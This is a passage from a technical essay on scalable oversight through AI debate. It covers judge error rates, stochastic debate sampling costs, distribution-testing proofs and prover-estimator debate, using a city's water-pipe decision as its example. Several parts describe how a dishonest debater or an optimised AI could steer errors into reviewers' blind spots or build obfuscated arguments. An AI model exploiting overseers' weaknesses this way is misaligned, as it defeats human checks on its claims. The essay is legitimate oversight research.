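Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, proposed a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Bob may then choose a rule that marks up to a share ε of all questions as unreliable, and he writes the answer himself whenever the debate reaches a marked question. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if some argument for her claim still holds when that share of the answers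 is wrong.

Under this rule, Bob could mark the query about new pipes and answer no. Alice would then need another way to support her conclusion, such as a test on pipes from the city's own streets. Without one, the false claim that won earlier would lose.

The difficulty lies in the phrase "of all questions". Irving distinguishes the questions people normally meet from those that trained debaters would ask them. Reviewers might be right about 99% of ordinary engineering questions, but the debaters could learn to end every debate on a question from the remaining 1%, which the reviewers always get wrong. Developers can observe which questions the debaters choose, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI systems that do research. They argue that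 optimisation concentrates these systems' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

Measuring ε is hard because nobody has the right answers to compare with, which is also why debate is useful. When a reader of Irving's post raised this, one reply suggested either paying larger teams with more time and expertise for better answers on a sample of questions, or raising ε until the method stops making progress on useful tasks and then lowering it a little. The first option could work for the question about pipes, but it would not reveal errors that the experts share. The second bases ε on whether the method still makes progress, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

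### What wrong verdicts do to training

Lechner and colleagues derive their result on wrong verdicts from a judge with a blind spot. The debaters face the same yes-or-no question in every round and never see the right answer, only the judge's verdict. They can choose from 4*d* arguments. If the right answer is no, the judge always says no. If it is yes, exactly one argument convinces him. The debaters can try two arguments per round, so they can try them all in 2*d* rounds. If they alternate between guessing yes and no during those rounds, they make *d* mistakes.

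Suppose the judge wrongly says no the first *k* times he hears the convincing argument. One failed attempt no longer rules out an argument, so the debaters have to try every argument *k* + 1 times. If *d* is 5 and *k* is 10, then ten rounds and 5 mistakes become 110 rounds and up to 55 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that no strategy can avoid growth in proportion to *dk*.

They also give a method that never does much worse, with at most 16*dk* mistakes on average. It runs 4*k* copies of the best learner and follows the majority. Each verdict goes to one randomly chosen copy, so *k* wrong verdicts can affect at most *k* copies. The method requires debaters who cooperate to learn the truth, whereas ordinary debate trains them as opponents.

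In another example, which does not depend on the judge rejecting one particular argument, a reliable judge gives the right verdict for three of the four possible pairs of arguments. If a third of the verdicts are corrupted so that they always favour the wrong answer, the verdict is right exactly half the time. The debaters then learn nothing from the verdicts and are wrong in half the rounds.

A judge with a blind spot is realistic, even if real training never comes near these worst cases. Suppose the strongest argument against the switch is that warm, stale water feeds bacteria, and the engineers who judge practice debates tend to dismiss it. The debaters will learn to stop raising it, and a later, open-minded judge may never hear it.

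### Does the AI compute more or know more?

Lechner and colleagues doubt that AI systems' greatest advantage will be in computation. They rely on the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard theoretical computer, possibly a quantum one, can efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows. If so, AI systems are unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the problems that Irving and colleagues gave to their all-powerful debaters. A system that appears to do so has probably learned something about the cases that occur in practice. Their example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

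The argument is strong against theorems that need unlimited debaters, but weaker against the 2023 theorems, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time. A computer can routinely run a billion-step simulation of the city's pipes that no engineer could repeat by hand, so an advantage in speed is enough to make supervision hard.

The line between computing and knowing also depends on whether the evidence is available. Suppose an AI has studied monitoring data from thousands of water systems and claims that a certain combination of pipe age and temperature usually comes before a rise in lead. If the council can get the data, the claim is a calculation, and Bob can point to the entry that Alice misread. If the AI cannot identify where it learned the pattern, the judge has no step to check and can only ask for a test that would come out differently if the claim were false.

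Experiments suggest that debate can help judges who lack relevant facts. Buhl and colleagues report that it has improved accuracy when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but not in settings with little or no such gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people judged debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries that required expert knowledge. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, so they were still wrong about two times in five.

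People's own knowledge may also have inflated some earlier results. *Confirmation Bias* (2026), by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, reanalysed studies that seemed to show that simple supervision methods succeed, and found that the human evaluators probably did well in part because they knew things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve. For forecasts, Lechner and colleagues are probably right about where the gap will lie, so it is more important that the judge can consult records and experiments.

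### The case for human judgement

There is still a good case for taking careful human judgement as the standard, and for some questions no other standard exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues begin with contracts, whose meaning depends on how people interpret them and, in a dispute, on a court. Whether a study's flaws are serious enough to exclude it also depends on human judgement. Even when an answer can be checked against the world, people have to decide whether an inventory is reliable, a sensor works or a test resembles conditions on the street.

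Without a debate, the council would rely on a few engineers who had skimmed the file. Under the 2023 theorems, a debate would give the council the verdict that reviewers would reach if they checked all 2,000 steps of the argument. Fallible people usually reach a better verdict when they are careful than when they are hasty, and the council has no better authority until the outcome is known.

The defence is weaker than it sounds, because the theorem does not require reviewers to be especially reflective. The oracle is whatever answer people give when asked, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in practice developers often replace it with a model trained on a limited sample of human judgements. More reflection cannot supply a fact that nobody has measured. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes supervision methods such as debate as ways to reduce hard problems to easier ones "where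 human judgment can be relied upon". The defence holds to the extent that debate reduces a problem to questions of this kind.

A blog post, *The limits of AI safety via debate*, describes a case in which the honest debater might lose. Both debaters know that accepted physics is deeply wrong. The honest one must argue against the physics the judge has learned, while the dishonest one can defend the textbook version and sound more plausible. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the honest debater can keep pointing out contradictions in accepted physics until the judge is ready for an alternative. The post's author found this largely convincing.

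Shah's reply works if the judge can see the contradictions. Engineers who believe new pipes are a fair stand-in for old ones may never find a contradiction by rereading the studies, but they would find one if the utility dug up some old pipes, ran chloraminated water through them and compared the results. The council can leave questions of meaning and adequacy to its reviewers and insist on a measurement wherever one is possible. It will then need to know how many pipes to test, because two pipes from the same street can give very different readings.

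## Check whether chance can be sampled

Similar pipes can give different readings, so the answer to the query "Does lead stay below 10 micrograms per litre?" is yes only with some probability. Theorem 6.2 of the 2023 paper allows the oracle's answers to vary at random like this, provided that the judge can ask the oracle the same query many times and get a fresh answer each time.

The theorem concerns a calculation of *T* steps, some of which depend on chance, that ends in yes or no. Alice claims that it ends in yes with a probability of at least 2/3, and Bob disputes this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater wins with a probability of at least 3/5.

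### How the debate runs

Irving and colleagues had warned that a debater who picks random events one at a time can build an improbable story out of plausible pieces. The 2023 protocol takes that choice away. The debaters go through the calculation in order and settle one step per round:

1. Alice states the probability that the step comes out as yes, given how the earlier steps came out. Suppose she states 0.90 for a pipe passing its test.
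2. The debaters produce a random number together. Alice asks a separate copy of Bob for a number between 0 and 1, and Bob asks a separate copy of Alice for another. They add the two and drop any whole part. If the copies answer 0.83 and 0.46, the sum is 1.29 and the joint number is 0.29.
3. The step comes out as yes if the joint number is no higher than Alice's probability. Since 0.29 is below 0.90, the pipe passes.
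4. Bob lets the round stand or stops the debate.

If Bob accepts every round, the judge adopts the result of the last step. If Bob stops the debate, the judge looks only at the disputed round, puts its query to the oracle many times, and calculates the share of yes answers. Bob wins if that share is too far from Alice's probability, and Alice wins otherwise.

The joint number is perfectly random if either debater's contribution is, so one honest debater keeps the draw fair. The separate copies matter because a debater who saw the other's number first could choose her own to make the pipe pass. A liar can then cheat only by stating a false probability, which the judge can test by sampling.

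An honest debater also has to know the right probabilities. In the proof, Alice estimates each one from a large sample, and Bob checks her estimate against his own sample. In training, the debaters would predict the probabilities instead of sampling.

### How small errors add up

If Alice overstates every probability slightly, each overstatement may be too small for Bob to notice, but together they may change the answer from no to yes. The theorem therefore needs a limit on how much small errors can grow, called the Lipschitz constant, *K*.

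Take the oracle's true probabilities, and compare them with any other set of probabilities for the same queries. Let δ be the largest difference between the two sets on any one query. A calculation is *K*-Lipschitz if replacing the true set with the other one always changes the probability of a final yes by less than *K* × δ. In symbols, for a calculation *M*, every question *x*, the true oracle *O* and any other oracle *O′*:

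|P[*M* says yes to *x* using *O*] − P[*M* says yes to *x* using *O′*]| < *K* × δ

*K* is about 1 if the calculation repeats the answer to one query. It is also about 1 if the calculation picks one of 1,000 inspection reports at random and repeats its finding, because the final probability is then an average over the reports. A majority vote among three answers can have a *K* of 1.5, since raising each answer's chance of being yes from 50% to 51% raises the chance of a yes majority from 50% to 51.5%. A calculation that ends in yes only if 50 separate answers are all yes can have a *K* close to 50. For any calculation, *K* is at most a fixed multiple of *T*.

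The protocol sets a number *d* equal to 150*K*, rounded up. If every probability that Alice states is within 1/*d* of the truth, the final probability is wrong by less than *K*/*d*, which is at most 1/150. The three parties work to different tolerances, so that an honest debater rarely loses a dispute through bad luck in sampling. These are the tolerances when *K* is 1 and *d* is 150:

| Party | Rule | Size when *K* = 1 |
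|---|---|---|
| Honest Alice | Her estimate is almost always within 1/(8*d*) of the truth | 0.08 percentage points |
| Honest Bob | He stops the debate if his estimate differs from Alice's by 1/(2*d*) or more | 0.33 percentage points |
| Judge | He rules against Alice if his estimate differs from hers by 1/(4*d*) or more | 0.17 percentage points |

Alice can therefore misstate every probability by up to a quarter of a percentage point, and Bob will almost certainly let the debate continue. If she is wrong by half a point or more, he will almost certainly stop it. If her error is between those sizes, he may or may not stop the debate, but if he does, the judge will side with him at least 98% of the time.

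The shading does little harm. If the true probability of a final yes is 2/3, shading can lower it to 0.66 at worst. Allowances for unlucky samples then lower Alice's chance of winning to 0.63, still above the promised 3/5. If the true probability is 1/3, shading can raise it to 0.34, and the allowances raise a lying Alice's chance to 0.40, the promised limit.

### What the judge pays

The judge makes O(*K*²) queries and needs O(*K*² + *l* log *T*) time, where *l* is the length of a query. The honest debater needs O(*K*²*T* log *T*) time. If *K* stays fixed, the number of queries does not grow with the length of the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the debate saves the judge substantial work only if *K* grows more slowly than the square root of *T*. A judge who ran the calculation himself would make at most *T* queries, so the debate saves him no queries once *K*² reaches *T*.

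When Bob stops a debate, the judge draws 192 × *d*² × ln 100 samples, where ln is the natural logarithm. With *K* = 1, the judge draws 192 × 22,500 × 4.6, or about 20 million, samples for a single disputed step. Doubling *K* quadruples the number to about 80 million.

The proof needs fewer than 20 million samples, because its constants are unoptimised. If *d* were 30*K* instead of 150*K*, the number of samples would fall to about 800,000. The same proof would still give an honest Alice a 3/5 chance of winning, and a lying Alice's chance would rise only from 0.40 to 0.43. The proof also uses a loose bound on sampling error. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives the same accuracy with a sixth of the samples, or about 130,000.

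Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The constants in the Lean version differ from the printed ones, and they advise readers to trust the Lean version. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean proof measures work only by the number of oracle queries and defines *K* for one question at a time, while the printed definition covers every question in a class. The code in Irving's *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023) uses a built-in random draw instead of the joint one.

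Even 130,000 samples is a lot for most arguments. A judge who runs a 2,000-step argument himself makes at most 2,000 queries and is right at least two thirds of the time, slightly better than the debate's three fifths. The debate's advantage is that he makes no queries if Bob never objects. Once Bob objects, the debate saves the judge queries only on very long arguments. Either number of samples is impossible when each query requires digging up a pipe and testing it on a rig for 12 weeks.

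### What the caffeine review samples

When a debate over the caffeine review ends on a disputed study, the judge polls raters. Only the rater changes from one sample to the next, because the students have already sat their exams and the published trials enter the calculation as fixed text. With 1,000 raters and a true share of 75%, the poll's result will usually be within about three percentage points of that share. More raters would narrow that margin, but the poll would still measure only raters' opinions.

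To sample the effect of caffeine itself, a researcher would have to run a new trial with new students. The students would then be the repeatable source, and the judge would need as many of them as the theorem requires.

### A chain of fifty steps

Arguments about what an action will do often form a chain. In the city's case, the plant has to keep the ratio of chlorine to ammonia right, the phosphate has to reach the old pipes, the scale has to stay hard, the water has to keep moving, and so on. Suppose lead stays low only if 50 such links all hold, and each holds independently with probability 0.99. The probability that all 50 hold is 0.99^50, or about 0.605. If each link holds with probability 0.98, it falls to about 0.364.

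Changing each link's probability by 0.01 changes the final probability by 0.241, so *K* is at least 24. Comparing links at 0.99 with links that are certain to hold raises that minimum to nearly 40. Both values exceed the square root of 50, about 7, so the saving is lost. A judge could go through the whole chain with 50 queries, while the printed protocol requires more than 11 billion samples at *K* = 24.

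A second gap is that the theorem covers only calculations that end in yes more than two thirds of the time or less than one third of the time, and both 0.605 and 0.364 lie between those limits. Excluding this range is a technicality for mathematical questions, but "about 60%" may be the most accurate forecast anyone can give.

The council could try to get around the gap by changing the question to "Is lead more likely than not to stay low?" The calculation would then simulate the chain 101 times and report the majority result. It would return yes about 98% of the time with links at 0.99 and about 0.2% of the time with links at 0.98, so the theorem would apply to both. But the same change of 0.01 per link now moves the final probability by about 0.98, so *K* is at least 98. That is more than 71, the square root of the calculation's 5,050 steps, so there is still no saving.

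Experience would rarely show which of the two figures is right. By the usual statistical standards, it takes about 800 trials to tell a link that fails once in 100 trials from one that fails twice, so an engineer who has seen 30 switches cannot have learned the difference. Two honest experts could therefore disagree by 0.01 on every link and reach opposite forecasts.

Whether a judge can rely on spot checks depends on how sensitive the calculation is to wrong answers. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider a single AI system that tries to convince a judge, with no opponent. They call a calculation robust if its output stays the same when a small share, ε, of the oracle's answers are wrong. For robust calculations, the judge can check only a sample of the answers, and in one of their protocols the size of that sample is proportional to 1/ε. They cite a proof by Barbara,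 Chiesa and Guan that sampling doesn't work in general when the output depends on every answer being right, because the judge would have to check them all.

Robustness allows a few answers to be completely wrong, while a small *K* allows every answer to be slightly wrong. The 50-link chain has neither property. A finding that most of 1,000 inspected pipes are sound has both if the majority is large. Chen and colleagues suggest that people can make many tasks robust by adding redundancy, for example by rewording a query or asking several people and taking the majority. That works for reviewers, but asking more often does not add redundancy to a chain of physical events, so a city would need a second safeguard in the pipes.

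### What the theorem assumes about the world

Theorem 6.2 treats each reply from the oracle as an independent draw whose probability depends only on the query. When the judge samples a disputed step, he also has to reproduce whatever the debate has already settled. If earlier rounds produced a hot summer and a break in the phosphate supply, he must test pipes in warm water without phosphate. Whether anybody can do this varies from one part of the city's question to another:

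| Quantity in dispute | One draw | Can the judge draw again? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether reviewers would call a study flawed | One reviewer's answer | Yes, by asking another reviewer |
| The share of service lines, the pipes from the main to a building, that contain lead | One randomly chosen address, dug up | Yes, by digging another hole |
| Whether an old pipe releases lead within 12 weeks of the switch | One old pipe on a test rig | Yes, while old pipes last |
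| How often a summer is hot enough to warm the water mains | One year of weather records | Only as far back as the records go |
| Whether lead rises at this city's taps after the switch | The switch itself | No |

One-off events, in the last row, fail most clearly. There are no draws before the decision and only one after it. Suppose Alice correctly states a probability of 0.8 that lead will stay low. A judge with a single draw sees a share of either 0% or 100%. Both are far outside his tolerance, so he rules against her whatever happens.

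The council might look for more draws in other cities. If 40 utilities have made the switch and lead stayed low in 32 of them, the rate for those utilities is 0.8. That may not be the probability for this city, which has its own mix of pipes, water and weather. Someone has to judge whether the 40 utilities are a fair comparison, so the query goes back to a person. The utilities chose to switch, often for reasons connected with their pipes or water, so the comparison also involves a dispute about causes.

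**Shared shocks.** Even a large sample may not consist of independent draws. Suppose that after a switch to chloramine, 5% of homes would have high lead in a mild summer and 35% in a hot one, and half of all summers are hot. The long-run chance for a home is 20%. Alice states 0.20, Bob stops the debate, and the judge tests 1,000 homes in one summer. He finds about 5% or about 35%, and Alice loses either way. Testing every home in the city would only measure that summer's rate more precisely, because all the homes share a single draw of the weather.

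Giving the weather its own step in the calculation fixes this. Alice first states the chance of a hot summer, then the chance of high lead given a hot summer. The judge can compare the first with weather records and test the second on rigs that run warm water. He can now sample both steps repeatedly, although 60 years of records give him only 60 draws, and a changing climate makes the older ones less relevant. But this only works for shocks that somebody thinks of in advance, and nobody would have written a step for a faulty batch of treatment chemical that reached every home in the sample.

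**Rare disasters.** Suppose the switch carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of a dosing failure that poisons a district. With *K* = 1, the judge tolerates an error of 0.17 percentage points. The risk is only 0.1 points, so Alice can state a probability of zero without being stopped. The proof's guarantee still holds, because an error that small can't move a final probability from below 1/3 to above 2/3. But the council cares about this risk because of how bad the result would be, and a yes-or-no forecast of the most likely outcome doesn't account for that.

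The council could ask whether the risk is below 1 in 1,000. A reliable calculation must answer yes if the true risk is 0.5 in 1,000 and no if it is 1.5 in 1,000. A change of 0.001 in the oracle's probability then changes the probability of a yes by more than a third, so *K* is over 333, and the printed protocol would need more than two trillion samples. Even without a debate, a tester would need about 3,000 independent trials to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the risk is 1 in 1,000, and there have not been 3,000 comparable switches anywhere.

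### Proofs about a population that anyone can sample

Theorem 6.2 uses sampling to check one step of a long calculation. Another group of proofs starts with a population that nobody has fully described but anyone can sample. An untrusted party, the prover, makes a claim about the population, and the judge tries to check it using fewer samples than he would need to work out the answer alone.

The judge can estimate a single proportion without help. Suppose Alice says that 5% of the city's service lines contain lead and Bob says 12%. The judge digs at 400 random addresses. He should find about 20 lead lines if Alice is right and about 48 if Bob is. Those numbers are far enough apart to tell which of them is right, whatever the size of the city.

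Claims about the whole population are much harder to check. Suppose a utility says it chooses homes for lead tests evenly from all one million taps, and an auditor sees only the addresses chosen. If the utility is secretly choosing from only half of the taps, each address still looks normal. The only sign is that addresses repeat more often than they should. In 3,000 draws, the auditor should see about 4 or 5 repeated pairs if the utility uses all the taps and about 9 if it uses half. With far fewer draws, the auditor would probably see no repeats in either case. The number of draws needed grows with the square root of the population, which for a million taps means some multiple of 1,000.

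*Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing* (Chiesa and Gur, 2017) studies how much a prover could reduce this number. In its model, the judge receives independent samples from an unknown distribution over *n* categories. He must accept if the distribution has the claimed property and reject if it is far from every distribution that has it. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same group of categories. For the utility that skips half of the taps, the distance is one half, because an even choice would give those taps a probability of 50% and the utility gives them zero.

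A judge with no prover can test any property with about *n* samples. If the prover describes the whole distribution in writing, the judge needs only about √*n*, because he only has to check that the samples match the description. But Chiesa and Gur prove that testing for evenness still takes about √*n* samples, however long the written proof is.

An honest utility that chooses taps evenly can tell the auditor only that every tap is equally likely. The auditor could have written that himself, so if he could check the claim with the utility's help, he could check it just as well alone. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Verification of Statistical Properties* that several provers who all know the distribution are no more help, for the same reason.

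Canonne and colleagues show that if the prover instead claims a distribution is far from even, the judge needs only a constant number of samples. One way to check such a claim is for the judge to toss a coin in secret. On heads he shows the prover an address from the utility's programme, and on tails he shows one he has picked evenly at random himself. The prover has to say which it is. If the programme skips half of the taps, a prover who knows which half can answer correctly about 75% of the time. If the programme is even, the two kinds of address look identical and nobody can do better than 50%. About a hundred rounds are enough to tell the difference, whether the city has a thousand taps or a million.

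The judge has to keep his random choices secret. Chiesa and Gur prove that if he reveals them as he makes them, the number of samples multiplied by the number of bits exchanged must be at least roughly the number of samples he would need alone. They also give a property that a judge with private choices can test with a constant number of samples and one short exchange, while a judge working alone would need about √*n* samples.

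These limits are less severe for a debate because they assume that every prover might be lying, and in a debate about the utility's sampling, one debater is honest. If the programme is uneven, Bob can say, "It never picks a home built before 1960, and half of all homes are that old." The judge draws 20 addresses. If the programme picked homes evenly, the chance of finding no older home among them would be about one in a million. The judge only has to check one share, not the whole distribution, so a few dozen samples at most are enough. But Bob has to know what the utility left out, so he needs as much information as Alice.

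*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) covers quantities such as the number of categories that occur, the entropy (a measure of how spread out the distribution is) and how far the distribution is from even. A judge working alone needs about *N*/log *N* samples to estimate any of these, where *N* is the number of possible categories. With an untrusted prover, he needs only about √*N*. *Interactive Proofs for General Distribution Properties* (Herman and Rothblum, 2024) extends the approach to a much wider class of claims, including ones that depend on what the categories are, such as the share of old pipes in each district. The judge then needs about *N*^(18/19) samples.

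| Claim about a population of *N* categories | Judge alone | Judge with an untrusted prover | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories are equally common | √*N* | √*N* | Chiesa and Gur |
| The categories are far from equally common | *N*/log *N* | A constant number | Canonne and colleagues |
| A stated number of categories, entropy or distance from evenness | *N*/log *N* | √*N* | Herman and Rothblum |
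| Any claim that a circuit with few layers can decide from a full description | Often *N*/log *N* or more | *N* to the power 18/19 | Herman and Rothblum |

The table leaves out constant factors and small logarithmic ones. For a million categories, √*N* is 1,000, *N*/log *N* is about 72,000, and *N* to the power 18/19 is about 480,000. With the omitted factors included, the last result saves no samples at any size a city would encounter. It matters in theory because it shows that a judge can check very general claims with a number of samples that grows more slowly than the population.

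Canonne and colleagues call it unrealistic in many situations to require √*N* samples from the judge, since a customer who wants to buy a dataset is unlikely to have a large part of it already. *Interactive Proofs For Distribution Testing With Conditional Oracles* (Biswas, Bun and colleagues, 2025) sharply reduces the number of samples needed by letting the judge sample only from a group he chooses. A utility can often do this, for example by digging only on streets built before 1930.

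PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification applies the same idea to prediction rules. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, suppose that a prover claims a rule makes nearly as few errors as the best rule of its kind. The rule might be "every house built before 1950 has a lead service line". Both the prover and the judge can draw examples from the same unknown population. The judge can estimate this rule's error rate by digging at a few hundred random addresses. It is harder to check that no rival rule, such as one with a 1938 cutoff, would do much better.

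The difficulty grows with the richness of the family of rules, measured by its VC dimension, *v*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. Learning the best rule from scratch takes a number of examples roughly proportional to *v*. *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2022) proves that checking somebody else's rule takes at least a number proportional to √*v*. Goldwasser and colleagues found families where checking takes far fewer examples than learning, and one where it takes as many, up to a logarithmic factor.

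Some of these samples are harder to get than others. In the service-line example, the city's register lists each address and building date, but finding out whether the pipe is lead means digging. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) shows that the judge needs only about 1/ε labelled examples, where ε is the error the judge will accept, if the labels follow a fixed rule and the prover has unlimited computing power. At an error of 5%, that means digging some multiple of 20 holes. According to Herman and Rothblum, the judge in that work may also draw many unlabelled examples, which here are entries in the register. A debate can again avoid some of this sampling, because Bob can name the better rule and the judge can compare the two rules at a sample of addresses where they disagree.

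### A survey of pipes and a change nobody has made

These proofs suit a survey of the city's existing pipes well. The pipes are already in the ground, the judge can choose addresses at random, and digging at one address doesn't change what he will find at the next. A debater who has studied every maintenance record can make detailed claims about pipe materials, ages and scale, and the council can check them by digging at a modest number of addresses. If the "yes" side argues that most lead lines carry a kind of scale that withstands chloramine, the council can test this by having a chemist examine a random sample of lines.

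The claim that matters most is about a different population, this city's taps two years after a switch, which nobody can sample. In PAC verification, the prover and the judge both draw samples from the distribution that the claim describes. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* gives a recent formal version, in which a designer states in advance the distributions for which the honest prover must succeed and those for which a dishonest one must fail. Specifying these distributions doesn't help if the judge's samples come from taps that still receive chlorine, because those samples, like the two sides' files of evidence, can be the same whether or not the switch would raise lead.

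In Herman and Rothblum's general protocol, an honest prover needs slightly more samples than there are categories before he can help a judge who has fewer. His advantage is that he has already seen the population. Neither debater can gain that advantage by computing when the question is about a change that nobody has made.

Switching one district first would give the council homes to sample, but those homes would all share one summer, one treatment plant and one batch of chemicals. The council could switch several districts in different years, but that would take longer than the two years the forecast covers.

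Before it decides, the council can sample only the parts of the forecast that have a repeatable source, such as old pipes on rigs, weather records and the share of lead service lines. Somebody then has to combine the results into one answer about the taps, and in the 50-link chain a single failed link is enough to overturn that answer.

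## Check how much the answer hangs on any one claim

When one false step overturns a 50-step argument, Bob has to find that step. In the debates so far he usually could, because he could count the primes in a range or rerun the machine's calculation. But both debaters may recognise that an argument is false without either being able to find the error.

### False arguments that nobody can refute

Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters know she is wrong, because they can run the Miller–Rabin test, which quickly shows that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice defends her claim by splitting it into ten smaller ones. Any number that isn't prime has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so she groups the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each contains no prime factor.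 Nine of these claims are true. To show which one is false, Bob would have to find the factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. RSA encryption relies on this difficulty.

If Bob guesses, he has one chance in ten of pointing to the right range. Alice then splits that range into ten, and it takes about 300 rounds to get down to a single number. Bob's chance of guessing right every time is one in 10^300.

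Alice's argument is an obfuscated argument. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose unplanned in early debate experiments. A computer model of the city's pipes could produce one too. If the model predicts that lead will vanish from every home, engineers will know something is wrong, but the error could be in any of thousands of inputs.

The 2023 protocols prevent obfuscation by making Alice write out every step of her argument. For the 600-digit number, she would have to write an entry for each of about 10^300 possible factors.

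### Giving Bob an easier job

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, no longer requires Bob to point to the false sub-claim. He only has to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice decides where the debate continues. Alice is the prover and Bob the estimator. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then comes out yes with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches her answer.
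2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of answers to the sub-claims is. A random draw picks one combination according to his figures. The aggregation rule, which both sides agreed beforehand, turns that combination into a yes or no for the claim.
4. If Alice said "too low", she earns 1 minus Bob's earlier probability when the result is yes, and loses that probability when it is no. If she said "too high", the gains and losses change places. If she said "about right", she earns nothing.
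5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for it.
6. Once the sub-claims are small enough, a person answers the final query, and that answer replaces the random draw in step 4.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. The amount at stake grows each round by a factor of ρ, which the developer fixes in advance. If ρ is 4 and there are two rounds of splitting, the stakes are 1/64 for the opening draw, 1/16 and 1/4 for the two splits, and 1 for the final query.

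In the example of the 600-digit number, Bob knows that the number isn't prime, so he gives "prime" a probability of 0%. When Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges, he says that exactly one range contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. Each range then has a 90% chance of containing no factor, but there is no chance that all ten contain none, which agrees with his 0%. Bob states probabilities for combinations because ten separate figures of 90% would multiply to a 35% chance that no range contains a factor, and Alice could exploit the mismatch.

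Alice picks a range and splits it again, and Bob estimates that each new range is 99% likely to be clear. To keep the numbers small, suppose the judge can check a range of this size. If Alice has said that Bob's estimate is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the remaining one, which averages to zero. She would gain on average only if she knew better than Bob where the factor was.

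### Why Alice cannot outguess an honest Bob

The proof has to show that an honest Bob can find good enough probabilities against any false argument without being much more capable than Alice. It relies on outcome indistinguishability, an idea from the theory of prediction. Bob's probabilities have this property if, across a collection of questions, Alice cannot tell the true answers from answers drawn at random according to those probabilities.

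Suppose Bob overrates claims about old pipes, and Alice has learned to say "too high" whenever one comes up. The theorem lets Bob consult Alice's strategy, so he can see when she would say this and lower his figures for those claims. He also corrects for any other pattern that gives her an advantage. Each correction requires an advantage of at least some amount δ, and the proof shows that such patterns run out after a number of corrections proportional to 2^*q*/δ², where *q* is the number of sub-claims in each split. Bob may still be wrong about many individual claims, but Alice can no longer gain an advantage of δ or more from his errors.

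Nobody can carry out these corrections, because each one requires the true answers. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training has to find one.

His size also grows quickly with the number of sub-claims, q, because the proof's upper bound includes a factor of 2^(3q). This factor is 512 for three sub-claims, over a billion for ten, and a 90-digit number for 99. Alice therefore has to split each claim into only a few parts.

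### Why true claims need sturdy arguments

Now suppose that the number is prime and Bob is the liar. He can state the same probabilities as before: 0% for "prime", 90% for each of the ten ranges and 99% for each range in the next split. Alice correctly says "too low" every time, but Bob's figures are consistent from round to round, so on average she earns nothing until the final query, where she earns 0.01. If Bob had been honest, she would have earned 1/64, or about 0.016, from the opening draw, so Bob loses less by lying.

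Bob's figures are identical in both cases, so the judge can't use them to tell a true argument of this kind from a false one. If the developer set ρ to 10 instead of 4, the opening draw would be worth only 1/1,000, and Bob would lose more by lying than by being honest. So the protocol works for true claims only if ρ is at least as large as the real fragility of the argument, and a large ρ makes the reward for honesty tiny.

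Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility with a property they call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of getting the wrong answer, the aggregation rule's result has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong. This must hold for every ε and however the errors coincide. The argument with ten ranges is 10-stable. If each sub-claim has a 10% chance of error and exactly one error occurs every time, the result is always wrong.

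The July 2026 version of the paper corrects this definition. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, an earlier version limited errors in conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of a sub-claim given the answers to others. In the example, that would have ruled out Bob's lie. If the first nine ranges are clear, his figures imply that the tenth certainly contains a factor, when it certainly doesn't. But in the protocol Alice can challenge only the overall probability of one sub-claim, which Bob misstates by just ten percentage points. The old definition could therefore make arguments look sturdier than they were. The new one limits errors in the overall probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, now among the paper's authors, found and fixed the mistake.

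With the corrected definition, Theorem 6.1 makes two promises about a debate with *d* levels of splitting:

- **Completeness:** Suppose Alice can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is ρ-stable, each on all but a share γ of questions. Then she has a truthful strategy that earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average against any Bob, on all but a share 2γ of questions.
- **Soundness:** For every Alice, there is a Bob of limited size who holds her average reward to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(*d*+1), plus a margin η.

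Soundness doesn't depend on stability. An honest Alice can lose her reward if her argument is fragile, but fragility doesn't help a dishonest Alice, because an honest Bob can give estimates that she can't distinguish from the truth.

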